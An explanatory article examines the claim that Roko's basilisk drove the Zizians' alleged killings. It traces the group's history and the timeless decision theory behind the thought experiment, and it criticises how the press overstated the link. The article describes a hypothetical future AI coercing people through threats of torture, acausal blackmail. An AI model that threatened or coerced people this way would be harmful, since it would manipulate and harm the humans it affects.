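# The claim that Roko's basilisk drove the Zizians' violence

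## The killings, the group and the thought experiment

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future artificial intelligence punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not help to create it. In 2025, news reports linked six violent deaths in the United States to a small group known as the Zizians. The claim that the basilisk had driven the group to violence came out of that coverage.

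### The group and its break with the rationalists

Outsiders coined the name "Zizians" after Ziz LaSota, a computer programmer and blogger from the San Francisco Bay Area whom the authorities describe as the group's leader. The people given this name do not use it or accept that they are a group with a leader. LaSota's lawyers have told a court that she avoids the term and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes them as young computer scientists who seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence.

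The Zizians came out of the rationalist community, a loose network that grew around the web forum LessWrong and its founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rationalists try to improve their own reasoning, and many of them regard advanced AI as a grave danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, teaches techniques for thinking clearly.

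LaSota started her blog in 2016 and took part in programmes run by rationalist groups. According to PBS's *A timeline of cultlike 'Zizian' group tied to killing* (2025), she broke with them in 2018, after they rejected her theory that the two hemispheres of a person's brain can hold separate values and genders. Other accounts describe a slower estrangement with more than one cause. The Nation (2025) reported that LaSota and a friend, Gwen Danielson, came to MIRI and CFAR events less and less often and talked online with people more sympathetic to their views on morality and technology. In *The Zizians*, a document written to warn AI researchers away from the group, Mojave described blog posts that grew steadily more bitter until LaSota was accusing both organisations of sexual and financial crimes. Mojave also thought that the group despised the two organisations for puzzling over what human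 values are when it thought the answer was already plain and required veganism.

The quarrel led to a police response on 15 November 2019, when CFAR was holding an alumni reunion at Westminster Woods, a camp in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. People in black hooded robes and Guy Fawkes masks blocked both entrances with vehicles, and camp employees called the sheriff, according to The Healdsburg Tribune's *Weird goings on at Westminster Woods*. Because someone had reported a gun, the response included a SWAT team, a helicopter and a bomb squad. Officers moved about 50 people, including children, out of the camp. They found a canister of pepper spray but no gun.

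Deputies concluded from flyers and a written plan at the scene that this was a protest against CFAR. The protesters would not give their names, so detectives identified them by their fingerprints. Officers arrested four people: LaSota, Danielson, Emma Borhanian and Alexander Leatham. The charges included felony false imprisonment and felony child endangerment. According to PBS, the four called their action a protest against sexual misconduct within rationalist organisations. In August 2022 the Coast Guard responded to a report that LaSota had fallen from a boat in San Francisco Bay, and an obituary followed. Authorities now allege that she faked her death to escape the charges from the protest.

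### Six deaths in four incidents

Borhanian was the first of the six people to die, three years to the day after the protest.

| Date | Place | Who died | Who killed them, or allegedly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022 | Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group | Curtis Lind, her landlord, who shot her during an attack on him |
| 31 December 2022 | Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle Zajko and others, prosecutors allege; she denies any part in it |
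| 17 January 2025 | Vallejo, California | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder, prosecutors allege |
| 20 January 2025 | Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent | Teresa Youngblut, prosecutors allege; she has pleaded not guilty |
| 20 January 2025 | Coventry, Vermont | Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group | Another Border Patrol agent, in the same shootout |

Lind owned a property in Vallejo where LaSota, Borhanian, Leatham and others lived in vans and box trucks. He had gone to court to evict them for unpaid rent. Two days before the eviction deadline, attackers ran a sword through him and partly blinded him, and he shot Borhanian dead. Officials concluded that he had acted in self-defence. They charged Leatham and another associate, Suri Dao, with the attempted murder of Lind and the murder of Borhanian, as WHYY's *A Vermont border agent’s death was the latest violence*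 reported. The murder charge rests on the theory that the attack caused her death. Lind survived, and was due to testify against them when someone stabbed him to death in January 2025.

Three days later, on the other side of the country, Border Patrol agents stopped a car carrying Youngblut and Bauckholt on a Vermont highway. Prosecutors allege that Youngblut opened fire on Maland. Another agent then wounded her and killed Bauckholt.

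Headlines often link the group to six killings, as in *Leader of Zizians, cultlike group linked to 6 killings, ordered held* (Skene, Ramer and Whittle, 2025). Six people did die, but the group's associates are alleged to have killed only four of them. A man defending himself killed one of the other two, and a federal agent killed the other. Any theory of the group's motives therefore has to explain four killings and the 2022 attack on Lind.

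The four incidents are "linked" through acquaintances, shared lodgings and guns, and no one faces a murder charge in more than one of them. Federal prosecutors have charged Michelle Zajko with lying to a Vermont gun dealer and accuse her of supplying the weapons in the Vermont shootout. Snyder and Youngblut knew each other. Police had contact with LaSota at the scene of the 2022 attack on Lind. A few weeks later, police arrested her at a Pennsylvania hotel where Zajko was staying, on a charge of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths. None of the charges reported against LaSota is for a killing. Fenton (November 2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would defend herself in a federal gun case.

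### Timeless decision theory

The basilisk depends on an unusual account of rational choice that Yudkowsky worked out and LaSota's circle took up. The usual starting point is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already studied you and put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

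Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, an agent picks the act with the best effects. Your choice can't change whether the money is already in the closed box, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way, so the theory recommends taking both. But people who reason like this tend to leave with $1,000, while people who take only the closed box tend to leave with a million. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, one-boxers can expect *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. The first amount is larger when *p* exceeds 0.5005, so one-boxers can expect more even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

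Yudkowsky's answer was timeless decision theory. The predictor made its forecast by working through, in some form, the same reasoning you are working through now. You should therefore choose as if you were deciding the result of that reasoning wherever it is run or predicted, both in your own head and in the predictor's model of you. On that view, taking only the closed box is the better choice.

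The same idea gives an attractive result in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects even against an exact copy of herself, because defecting pays more whatever the copy does. But the copy will do whatever she does, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each and $1 each. A timeless reasoner sees this and cooperates. No signal has to pass between the players, who could live centuries apart, so people call such arrangements "acausal".

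Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares later developed a successor, functional decision theory, which gives the same answer to the two-box problem. Mojave, a hostile witness, called it the theoretical basis of the Zizians' social conduct. That claim makes it necessary to distinguish the theory behind the basilisk from the basilisk itself, because a person can accept the theory and reject the basilisk, as Yudkowsky does.

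### Roko's argument

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko used Yudkowsky's decision theory to attack Yudkowsky's idea of what a good AI would want. That idea was "coherent extrapolated volition": very roughly, the AI would pursue what humanity would want on fuller reflection. LessWrong's own encyclopedia entry on the episode preserves the main passages of the post. The reasoning goes like this:

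1. A powerful AI that cared about human welfare would prevent a great deal of harm, so by its own values it would have been better for it to exist sooner.
2. It cannot reach back and hurry its makers along, because nothing it does can have effects in the past.
3. People who live before it can, however, think about what it will do. If they predict that it will punish those who failed to help, some of them may help.
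4. An AI that reasons timelessly would treat its own policy and their prediction of that policy as linked, like the choices of the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma. It would then have a reason to be the kind of AI that punishes.
5. The threat can only move people who have thought of it. The punishment would therefore fall on those who knew and did not help, and would spare those who had never heard of the idea.

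Roko's own example was narrower than most retellings. It concerned potential donors who knew about threats to human survival and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because of its last step, in which merely reading the post was supposed to put the reader in danger.

### Why most readers rejected it

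Commenters on LessWrong immediately objected that the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat. By the time it exists, the people of the past have either helped or not, so punishing them would use resources and gain it nothing. This objection is decisive if the AI uses causal decision theory, but less so if it uses timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded this in 2014, saying that anyone who thinks rational agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma has already cast doubt on the principle behind the objection.

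A second reply also works on timeless assumptions. Suppose the AI would gain *b* if a threatened person gives in and lose *c* by punishing one who does not, and the chance of giving in is *q*. Committing to the threat is worthwhile only if *q* × *b* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *c*. Against someone who never gives in to blackmail, *q* is zero, so the AI can expect only to lose *c*. It therefore has no reason to make the threat, and the person who would have ignored it is safe. Yudkowsky made this point in 2010, in his first response to Roko, when he argued for accepting acausal bargains that benefit both sides and ignoring every attempt at acausal blackmail. No one has turned this into a general proof, and according to LessWrong's entry, a formal account of a blackmail-free equilibrium is still missing. But no one has shown that a timeless reasoner would have to yield, either.

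The argument also requires the victim to know that the threat is real. In the simplified version, the earlier agent knows this because it can read the later one's source code, but no human has that kind of knowledge about a future superintelligence. Without it, the AI does best by letting people believe in the punishment and then not carrying it out, and people who can work that out have no reason to believe in it. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. He added that an AI that tortured people would hardly count as benevolent.

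### The ban and the legend

Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, pointed out that Roko took the prospect of punishment as a reason never to build an AI of the kind Yudkowsky had proposed. Retellings often present the basilisk instead as a threat meant to get people to help build the AI with money or labour. When a commenter said that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to the institute's gates than donations, Roko answered that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks".

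Yudkowsky reacted furiously. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years; the ban had lapsed by the time Bensinger wrote. Roko had mentioned that one person at MIRI, then under another name, was having terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky said he acted partly to spare others the same. He later said that he had never believed Roko's scenario, but worried that some repaired version of it might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it.

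The ban backfired. Writers on other sites took it as proof that LessWrong's users believed in the basilisk, and the users could not easily respond on their own forum. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time and said that at least some members accepted the premises that made it dangerous. According to Bensinger, writers who described the basilisk as a tool for recruiting donors never cited anyone who had used it that way.

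Bensinger's account and the LessWrong entry both come from the community they defend, and the ban left little evidence for either side. Still, neither says that nobody there believed the idea. Gwern Branwen, a long-standing LessWrong user, said "only a few" seemed to take it very seriously.

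## How the basilisk entered the news reports

Writers who connected the Zizians with Roko's basilisk made claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the group came out of a community where people knew the idea and argued about it. A stronger claim is that LaSota feared or dwelt on the basilisk, or something like it, and the natural evidence for that is her own writing. The strongest is that belief in the basilisk caused or guided the killings. That claim needs evidence about the people whom prosecutors accuse of killing someone, who do not include LaSota.

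### The warning site

The connection between the basilisk and the Zizians predates all six deaths. After the protest at Westminster Woods in November 2019, a writer using the name Apollo Mojave published *The Zizians* on zizians.info. In the New York Times article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started*, Beam (2025) described the writer as an anonymous rationalist and credited the site with coining the group's name.

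Mojave meant the warning mainly for AI safety researchers. By this account, LaSota approached them with offers of "mental tech". Mojave told anyone LaSota had contacted to read two sections before getting involved, one on the group's sleep practices and one on Roko's basilisk.

In a short section on the basilisk, Mojave quoted LaSota's remark on her blog that she had spent a long time "suffering from Basilisks", and guessed that she had got over the anxiety by trying to become a basilisk herself. There were no killings to explain yet. Mojave presented basilisks as a preoccupation of LaSota's, and instead used decision theory to explain the group's behaviour, such as the protesters' screaming at police.

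Mojave had read the blog closely and quoted from it, so the document is more useful than some later accounts. But Mojave was hostile, relied in places on unnamed informants, and marked several inferences as guesses.

### The coverage of early 2025

In late January 2025, about a week after the Vermont shootout, the journalist Max Read published a newsletter essay of some 4,700 words that explained the group without the basilisk. He had much of the same material as Mojave and quoted the same lines from the protesters' flyer, on how good will "punish all those who would build" hell. Mojave had printed those lines under the heading of Roko's basilisk, while Read treated them as part of the story of the protest. His history of the group focuses on LaSota's quarrel with MIRI and CFAR, her strict veganism and her theory of good and bad brain hemispheres. He blamed rationalist culture for repeatedly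 producing cult-like groups. In his view, it attracts people who feel inadequate and want company, then teaches them not to dismiss an argument merely because it sounds mad.

The basilisk was in a headline by mid-February, after police in Maryland arrested LaSota. Al-Sibai covered the arrest for the technology site Futurism in *Police Arrest Alleged Leader of “Roko’s Basilisk” Cult Linked to Multiple Murders*. The article gives LaSota's surname as "DeSota" and connects the arrest to the killing of the Border Patrol agent. But police had arrested her on trespassing, obstruction and gun charges, as The Wall Street Journal reported in *A Silicon Valley Intellectual Society Kicked Them Out* (2025).

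Al-Sibai placed Yudkowsky and LessWrong at the center of the affair and noted that the forum had hosted Roko's post. This associates the basilisk with the affair, but the only evidence about LaSota herself is the phrase "suffering from Basilisks", which Al-Sibai credited to "an online detractor" and which matches Mojave's wording. Al-Sibai explained the phrase as code for ethical anxiety. If that is what LaSota meant, the phrase doesn't show that she feared Roko's AI, and the headline is unsupported. Later in the article, Al-Sibai traced the group's beliefs to rationalism and wrote that its "ideological stew" seemed to have led to the killings, a claim about motive that doesn't single out the basilisk.

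Futurism's editors kept the label. A later article, on LaSota's faked death, opened by calling the group an alleged cult "informed by" a "murderous" hypothetical superintelligence, and linked to another piece with "Roko's Basilisk Murder Cult" in its headline. The writer gave no evidence for the connection and said it was unclear who had killed Lind or why.

Evan Ratliff had been reporting on the group for years when Wired published his long article about it on 21 February. Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025), a recommendation that shares the article's title, lists Roko's basilisk beside timeless decision theory and "vegan anarchotranshumanism" as terms that make the story hard to explain. This, too, only associates the basilisk with the story. The first half of Ratliff's article likewise mentions basilisks only as community jargon. In another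 passage he used the word to describe his own position as a reporter who, after examining the group's story, felt trapped in its world and subject to its terms. The metaphor suits an idea that supposedly harms whoever learns it, but it doesn't help explain why anyone killed.

Other outlets gave a different explanation or none. WHYY reported that the group's goals were unclear. Romano's (2025) explainer for Vox, *The post-rationalist murder spree’s so-called “cult” leader has finally been arrested. What?*, began with technology culture in general, where people who exploit communities of dreamers often produce dogmatic thinking and rigid loyalty to a leader or an idea.

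The Nation came much closer to claiming a motive in March. Its reporter called the fear that AI could annihilate humanity the constant part of the group's ideology, and wrote that only the Zizians had "allegedly murdered anyone" because of such fears. But fear of extinction is different from fear of the basilisk. An AI could kill everybody without singling out those who failed to help its makers, as Roko's does. Yudkowsky, for example, fears extinction but not the basilisk, so evidence that LaSota's circle feared extinction does not show that they believed in the basilisk.

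### The New York Times article and its retelling

In July 2025 Beam offered better evidence for the claim that LaSota was preoccupied with the basilisk. He had attended rationalist meet-ups and spoken with dozens of rationalists, though LaSota declined an interview. He wrote that she "could not stop thinking about the basilisk" and cited a sentence from her blog in which she recalled coming to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe.

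This is LaSota's own statement that she had feared torture by future AIs, and it is more direct than anything Futurism had offered. But it does not match Roko's argument well. Beam had just explained that the basilisk tortures people who do not help to build it, whereas the AIs in LaSota's sentence are hostile and punish her for trying to save the world. The phrase "could not stop thinking" is also Beam's, not LaSota's. Her single sentence, in the past tense, shows that she once held a belief, but readers would need the rest of her writing to tell whether she dwelt on it.

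Beam did not claim that the basilisk motivated the violence. Later in the article he wrote that revenge and mental health problems seemed to lie behind the killings more than ideology did. That remark comes in a passage about rationalists' reactions, so it may partly reflect the opinion of people with an interest in playing down ideology. Still, the article contains an explicit doubt that ideology of any kind was the main cause, and others went on to cite it for LaSota's belief in the basilisk.

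Al-Sibai, in *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders*, retold Beam's article for Futurism and left that doubt out. In the retelling, LaSota is "obsessed with" the basilisk, and the AI tortures its "opponents", whereas Beam had written that it tortures people who did not help bring it into existence. Al-Sibai conceded that it was hard to say how much LaSota's thinking had influenced her followers. A photo caption again misspells LaSota's surname, as "LaLasota". A copy of Beam's article on a personal blog carries a version of the headline that ends "Then She Started Killing", although Beam wrote that LaSota had not been charged with carrying out any of the killings.

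### Wikipedia's wording

Wikipedia's editors condensed this coverage into a few sentences in two articles, one on the thought experiment and one on the group. A March 2026 copy of the first article, *Roko's basilisk*, has an earlier wording.

| Wikipedia article | Wording | Strength of claim | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's basilisk, March 2026 | The idea "heavily influenced" the Zizians' philosophy, and LaSota "believes the basilisk to be real" | Preoccupation, plus influence on the whole group | Beam |
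| Roko's basilisk, November 2026 | The New York Times reported that LaSota was "preoccupied" with it | Preoccupation, attributed to the newspaper | Beam |
| Zizians, November 2026 | Fixation on apocalyptic scenarios such as the basilisk "drives extreme actions" | Motive | Ratliff, in Wired |

Beam's article does not support the March wording. He connected the basilisk only with LaSota and never wrote that it had shaped the others' beliefs. The March wording also added the present tense of "believes", whereas her blog sentence describes a belief she had formed earlier. By November the editors had removed the claim about the group's philosophy and no longer called LaSota "the leader of the cult", but they had not added Beam's remark about revenge and mental health.

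Wikipedia's editors also took a quotation from Anna Salamon, CFAR's director, out of context, and the mistake was still there in November. Salamon told Beam that there was an "all-or-nothing thing" in which AI brings either utopia or death for everybody, and that this was already some way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. In Beam's article, she is talking about apocalyptic rhetoric in the rationalist movement as a whole. The editors put the quotation in the article on the basilisk and introduced it as a comment on the Zizians' beliefs. Salamon does not mention the basilisk in the quotation.

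The sentence in the article on the Zizians is the plainest statement of the motive claim in any of these texts. The two causes it gives are the fixation on apocalyptic scenarios and "heroic responsibility", a rationalist phrase for holding oneself responsible for how things turn out, whatever other people do. The only source cited is Ratliff's article, which uses basilisks as jargon and as a metaphor for his own reporting. Neither use supports a claim about what drove anyone to act. Perhaps an editor was summarising his account of the group's fears and used the basilisk as a familiar example. It is an odd example because the AI in Roko's scenario is benevolent and the scenario is not apocalyptic.

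### Doubters and rival explanations

Few writers explicitly called the basilisk link overstated. Beam's sentence about revenge comes closest, but it concerns ideology in general. One rationalist reader mocked his statement that rationalists like to talk about the basilisk, joking that every meetup starts with a prayer to it. The reader was criticizing Beam's picture of the community and did not address what LaSota believed.

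Beam raised a more pointed doubt in an interview with Jessica Taylor, a rationalist who had been friendly with some of the group. Beam wrote that it was hard to see how stabbing a landlord would help humans build safe AI or achieve any other coherent goal. The objection applies to the basilisk as much as to any other doctrine about AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger on CFAR's board, questioned how much LaSota owed to rationalist ideas. He told The Wall Street Journal that she clearly had many "unique and extreme ideas" before she met the community. He told Beam that if she had never discovered rationalism, the odds were about 55 per cent that she would be leading a different cult. That would make any one rationalist thought experiment less important, but his estimate is barely better than even, and a CFAR board member has reasons to prefer this answer. Salamon's explanation was that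 LaSota and her friends had come to the Bay Area hoping to be main characters in the story of AI, found that they were not, and decided to be main characters anyway.

Other writers blamed an idea other than the basilisk. In August 2025, Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who also spoke to Beam, published *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* in Asterisk, counting perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. In a passage that Ian Leslie quoted in his newsletter, *The Ruffian*, Brennan wrote that the Zizians stabbed their landlord and got into a shootout "because they believed an obscure version of decision theory". Brennan treated as settled some facts that the courts have yet to decide. Leslie also emphasized the power of belief, arguing that people tend to underestimate how sincerely others can hold wild ideas. He cited the siege at Waco, where the FBI could not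 quite believe that the Branch Davidians meant what they said about the end of the world.

Brennan and Beam disagree about whether ideology was behind the violence. Neither blames the basilisk, but an explanation that omits the basilisk is weaker evidence against it as a motive than an argument that rules it out.

At least one defendant has rejected the coverage entirely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported on a 20-page handwritten letter from a Maryland jail in which Michelle Zajko complained that the media had portrayed her friends as the devil and the Manson family "all rolled into one". She denied murdering her parents and wrote that the group "aren't a murder cult". Prosecutors did not charge her over her parents' deaths until June 2026. Because she denies the killings, her letter does not help in choosing between possible motives for them.

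### What the motive claim requires

For the basilisk to have driven the killings, four things would have to be true:

1. LaSota believed in a basilisk, whether Roko's or a version of her own.
2. The people accused of the killings shared the belief.
3. The belief recommends violence.
4. The killings fit what it recommends.

Nearly all the evidence in the press concerns LaSota's own belief, and there is less of it than the number of articles suggests. Mojave and Beam both quoted her blog, and Al-Sibai relied first on a phrase Mojave had quoted and then on Beam, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the blog itself.

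The coverage contains almost nothing on whether the accused shared LaSota's belief. Her belief could still have mattered if she directed them. Beam reported that prosecutors suggest she was the force behind the violence, although they have not charged her with any of the killings. But if her friends acted out of loyalty to her, the basilisk would at most explain her instructions, not why they obeyed.

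It is also unclear why a believer would turn to violence. In Beam's summary, the lesson of the basilisk is that engineers should drop everything and build the AI now, which is a reason to work or give money. A version that gave people a reason to kill would differ a good deal from Roko's, and anyone claiming this motive would need to find that version in what LaSota or the accused wrote. They would also need to show why it would lead a believer to kill these victims, who were a landlord, a retirement-age couple in Pennsylvania and a border agent at a traffic stop. None of them is known to have had any part in building AI or holding it back.

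## What LaSota wrote about basilisks and about refusing threats

The phrase "suffering from basilisks" comes from *Net Negative*, a post on LaSota's blog, Sinceriously. The post is about a CFAR workshop on AI safety strategy that she attended in 2016. She warned readers that her memories of the workshop were old and frayed.

### What she feared, and when

The passage on basilisks is four sentences long. Someone LaSota called "Person A", whom a commenter identified as Anna Salamon, asked about LaSota's experiences with basilisks. LaSota answered that she had told two friends and a CFAR staff member that she was suffering from them, but had refused to give details. She refused to give Person A details too, because sharing them "seemed like a way to be net negative", meaning to do more harm than good.

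LessWrong's entry *Roko's basilisk* explains that on the forum a basilisk is any information that harms or endangers the people who hear it. LaSota treated her basilisks as ideas of that kind by keeping silent about them, which counts against Al-Sibai's reading of the phrase as code for ethical anxiety. But she wrote of basilisks in the plural and did not say that Roko's was one of them.

In The New York Times, Beam quoted a sentence from elsewhere on the blog about the "coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" that would torture LaSota if she kept trying to save the world. ("Unfriendly" is rationalist jargon for an AI whose goals conflict with human welfare.) The sentence gives the missing detail for at least one such fear, but it is undated. If this was among the basilisks she mentioned at the workshop, she believed it by 2016. She probably came to believe it after 2012, when she started reading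 about the dangers of AI and giving money to MIRI.

In a comment under *Net Negative*, LaSota described how she dealt with such threats. She probably wrote it in late 2020 or later, since an earlier comment in the thread refers to a "smear site", apparently Mojave's, as a year old. Another writer had admitted that she sometimes did wrong when her brain screamed that she would suffer eternally for doing right. LaSota replied that she never knowingly did wrong, and that this held even "when I will actually suffer eternally for it". As proof, she pointed readers to passages on her blog marked "infohazard", and added, "If you would do evil in the depths of hell, you are evil."

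LaSota seems to have decided that the threat of torture should not affect what she did, whether or not the torture would really happen. Yudkowsky had given Roko a more reassuring answer, that an AI has no reason to threaten people who ignore blackmail.

In *Net Negative*, LaSota mainly feared that her own efforts would make the world worse. She thought she might be so much more determined than wise that she would help destroy the world while sure she was saving it. She offered to leave the AI safety movement for good if two-thirds of a small panel judged that she would do net harm. The post gives little support to Beam's claim that she "could not stop thinking about the basilisk".

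### A threat that works the other way

LaSota's version of the threat differs from Roko's on nearly every point.

| | Roko's version | LaSota's version |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the threat | One benevolent AI | All unfriendly AIs, acting together |
| Whom they would punish | People who knew the AI might exist | LaSota |
| For what | Failing to help build it | Continuing to try to save the world |
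| What yielding means | Giving money or work to the project | Giving up on saving the world |

The two threats give the same person opposite incentives. A donor who gives everything to building a good AI is safe from Roko's AI, but is the sort of person the coalition would want to stop. LaSota did consider giving up in 2016, but the reason she gave was the harm she might do.

Both versions are still acausal blackmail, and neither gives a person who complies any reason to hurt anyone. Someone who gave in to Roko's AI would donate or do research, and someone who gave in to the coalition would find another career. Any case for violence in LaSota's ideas must therefore come from what she wrote about refusing to give in.

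### Never yielding to a threat

Mojave described the group's rule as a use of functional decision theory, the successor to timeless decision theory. By this reasoning, surrendering to coercion means choosing to be the kind of person it works on, while a reputation for fighting bitterly makes you too much trouble to coerce.

LaSota recalled thinking something similar at the workshop. She and Salamon had discussed what would happen if Salamon used things LaSota had told her in confidence to get her out of the rationalist community. LaSota said she would retaliate, probably with a LessWrong post accusing Salamon of prejudice. Saying this surprised part of her, but she reasoned that if the right thing to do was always to surrender, "the right thing would always lose. Deterrence was necessary."

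An invented example shows why this can be sound. Suppose a blackmailer gains 10 if his victim yields, and loses 2 if she doesn't and he carries out the threat. The victim loses 5 by yielding and 50 if he carries it out. Once he has made a threat he means to keep, she loses less by yielding. A blackmailer who can foresee that will make the threat, and may well make further demands later.

Now suppose he knows that she always refuses. He would lose 2 by threatening her and following through, and nothing by leaving her alone. So he leaves her alone, and she avoids losing 5 because she was willing to lose 50.

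This works only if blackmailers predict her behavior correctly. A blackmailer who thinks she will yield with probability *q* expects to gain 10*q* − 2(1 − *q*), which is positive whenever *q* is above one in six, so she has to convince him that it is lower than that. Some may still misjudge her. Suppose a fraction *e* of the people who would blackmail someone known to yield also threaten her, and carry out the threat when she refuses. She then loses an average of 50*e* per potential blackmailer, while someone who yields loses 5, so refusing is the better policy only if *e* is below one in ten.

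The reasoning fails against a sheriff with an eviction order. Suppose the tenant loses 5 if she leaves and 50 if deputies drag her out. The sheriff will enforce the order whatever her policy is, because his decision to come didn't depend on predicting her response. A reputation for refusing therefore doesn't reduce either loss, and she does better by leaving. A landlord who had known about that reputation might never have rented to her, but that doesn't help her once he has. The court also has a reputation to protect. If judges gave way to every tenant who promised to fight, more tenants would promise it, so by the same logic the court should never back down.

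LaSota wrote in a comment under *Net Negative* that when she does decision theory, she imagines living through both outcomes in turn, first the one she means to "collapse" by refusing and then the real one. The phrase "collapse the timeline", which Mojave listed among the group's sayings, presumably refers to this. Such mental preparation makes sense against a good predictor, who will leave her alone only if she would go through with the refusal. Against the sheriff, however, she gets the outcome she has prepared for and expects to prevent.

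### Whether she misread the theory

Mojave accepted that this could often be a valid way to think, but objected that LaSota and her friends applied it to every situation without asking who was stronger. Mojave argued that someone who can't do the other side much harm in a fight will end up in jail or dead.

Commenters on LessWrong argued about whether decision theory itself or LaSota's reading of it was at fault. One thought she had taken the theory to say that you should always retaliate aggressively. Another called that a caricature, but said she was following a real part of the theory. A causal reasoner retaliates when it will improve matters, while on a timeless view you might retaliate even when it makes things worse, as long as people can predict your retaliation so reliably that you rarely have to carry it out.

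That reply gets the logic right, and the worked example has the same form. But the logic applies only if the other party is choosing what to do partly by predicting your policy. One critic pointed out that this is an empirical claim about each situation and is usually false. When people are not acting against you strategically, the critic wrote, you end up walking into bullets that were not meant for you. Others doubted that the theory requires anything unusual of ordinary people, who already keep promises and resent bullies without calculating. The theory is also not fully formalised, so nobody could have used it to work out how to treat a police officer.

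LaSota applied the rule well beyond the cases where it is safe. She wrote that to avoid being manipulated by self-fulfilling prophecies, you sometimes have to do things that amount to "driving straight in chicken against a universe with no verbalizably visible driver". In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Driving straight can work because the other driver may see that you won't swerve, and swerve first. LaSota may have suspected that there was a driver she could not describe, but a person who follows her advice will also refuse to yield when nothing on the other side can react.

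### The flyer and "trying to become one"

Mojave thought LaSota had resolved her anxiety about basilisks by "trying to become one", and gave two pieces of evidence. The first was that LaSota supported "Nuremberg Trials" for meat-eaters after the singularity, when AI far surpasses humans, though Mojave conceded that LaSota did not write about this publicly. The second was the flyer for the 2019 protest at Westminster Woods.

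The flyer asked what would really prevent an "evil/unjust singleton", a singleton being one power that controls the whole future. It declared that "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it". This looks something like a basilisk, since a future power punishes people for what they did before it won, and the flyer warns them in advance. But the punishment is for building hell, whereas Roko's AI punishes people for failing to help. The flyer also said that feeling safe because good would destroy hell "puts the cart before the horse". In context, it seems to argue mainly against complacency about evil AI.

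Mojave interpreted the people who "would build" hell as non-vegans who believe in the singularity, and probably others as well. That reading is plausible because LaSota wrote in *Net Negative* that "flesh-eating monsters" had created hell on Earth, and she worried that humans would build hell "across the stars".

The flyer therefore supports the claim that LaSota's circle wanted retribution. It doesn't show that she took up retribution to cure a fear of torture, and in her comment about eternal suffering she described facing such threats differently. Mojave also misread her ethics, if LaSota's own account is accurate. The warning traced the group's ethics to the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, and LaSota replied that she was not a Benthamite and had never thought that pleasure and pain were all that mattered.

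### Animals, hemispheres and MIRI

Much of what LaSota wrote about good and evil starts from animals. She was a vegan before she became interested in AI, and when she learned about the singularity, her first concern was how to make it benefit all sentient life. In one story she told at the workshop, she called four ants in her bathtub "people", though she said she didn't know whether ants had feelings. She killed them anyway, because moving them might have made her late for work, which she judged would probably make the world worse in the long run. Mojave quoted the story to show how highly LaSota valued insects, but left out this reasoning. The full version shows that LaSota thought killing a person could be right if enough was at stake, which is closer to a justification for violence than anything in her remarks on basilisks.

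LaSota also sorted people by brain hemisphere. In Mojave's summary of the theory, each hemisphere is a separate person with a fixed "core" that is either "good" or "nongood". About 95 per cent of people in this theory have no good core, and only the one in about 400 who have two are capable of full altruism. LaSota counted herself among them. In *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*, Danielson claimed to have created the hemisphere theory, said the work was unpublished, and called the versions online distorted. If the summary is roughly right, a believer has little reason to persuade opponents, since most of them can never become good.

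The refusal doctrine appears most clearly in LaSota's quarrel with MIRI. She alleged that people there had covered up sexual misconduct and then paid a blackmailer to keep quiet. Nobody has proved this, and LaSota admitted that the accounts conflicted and came from people of "varying degrees" of trustworthiness. One reader objected that her post contained no significant evidence for most of the allegations, and that the supposed criminal investigations had led to no known trial.

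On LaSota's views, paying a blackmailer would be a serious failure even apart from what the payment concealed. She wrote that MIRI's people had improvised "instead of computing what moral lines they'd never yield", and called this the behaviour of a causal decision theorist. She applied the rule to herself when she decided to publish, which she compared to charging a machine-gun position. She thought Salamon might be able to predict her and get rid of her first, but that if fear of this stopped everyone, nobody would ever speak up.

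### Could the fear have produced the doctrine?

A LessWrong reader frightened by a basilisk had good reason to take Yudkowsky's advice and ignore the threat. LaSota might have learned to refuse threats from imaginary AIs this way, and then started refusing threats from people. The dates allow this. By her own account, she was suffering from basilisks by 2016, when she still did not really believe that timeless decision theory applied between humans. By the time she wrote her comments on *Net Negative*, she was applying it to MIRI and Salamon.

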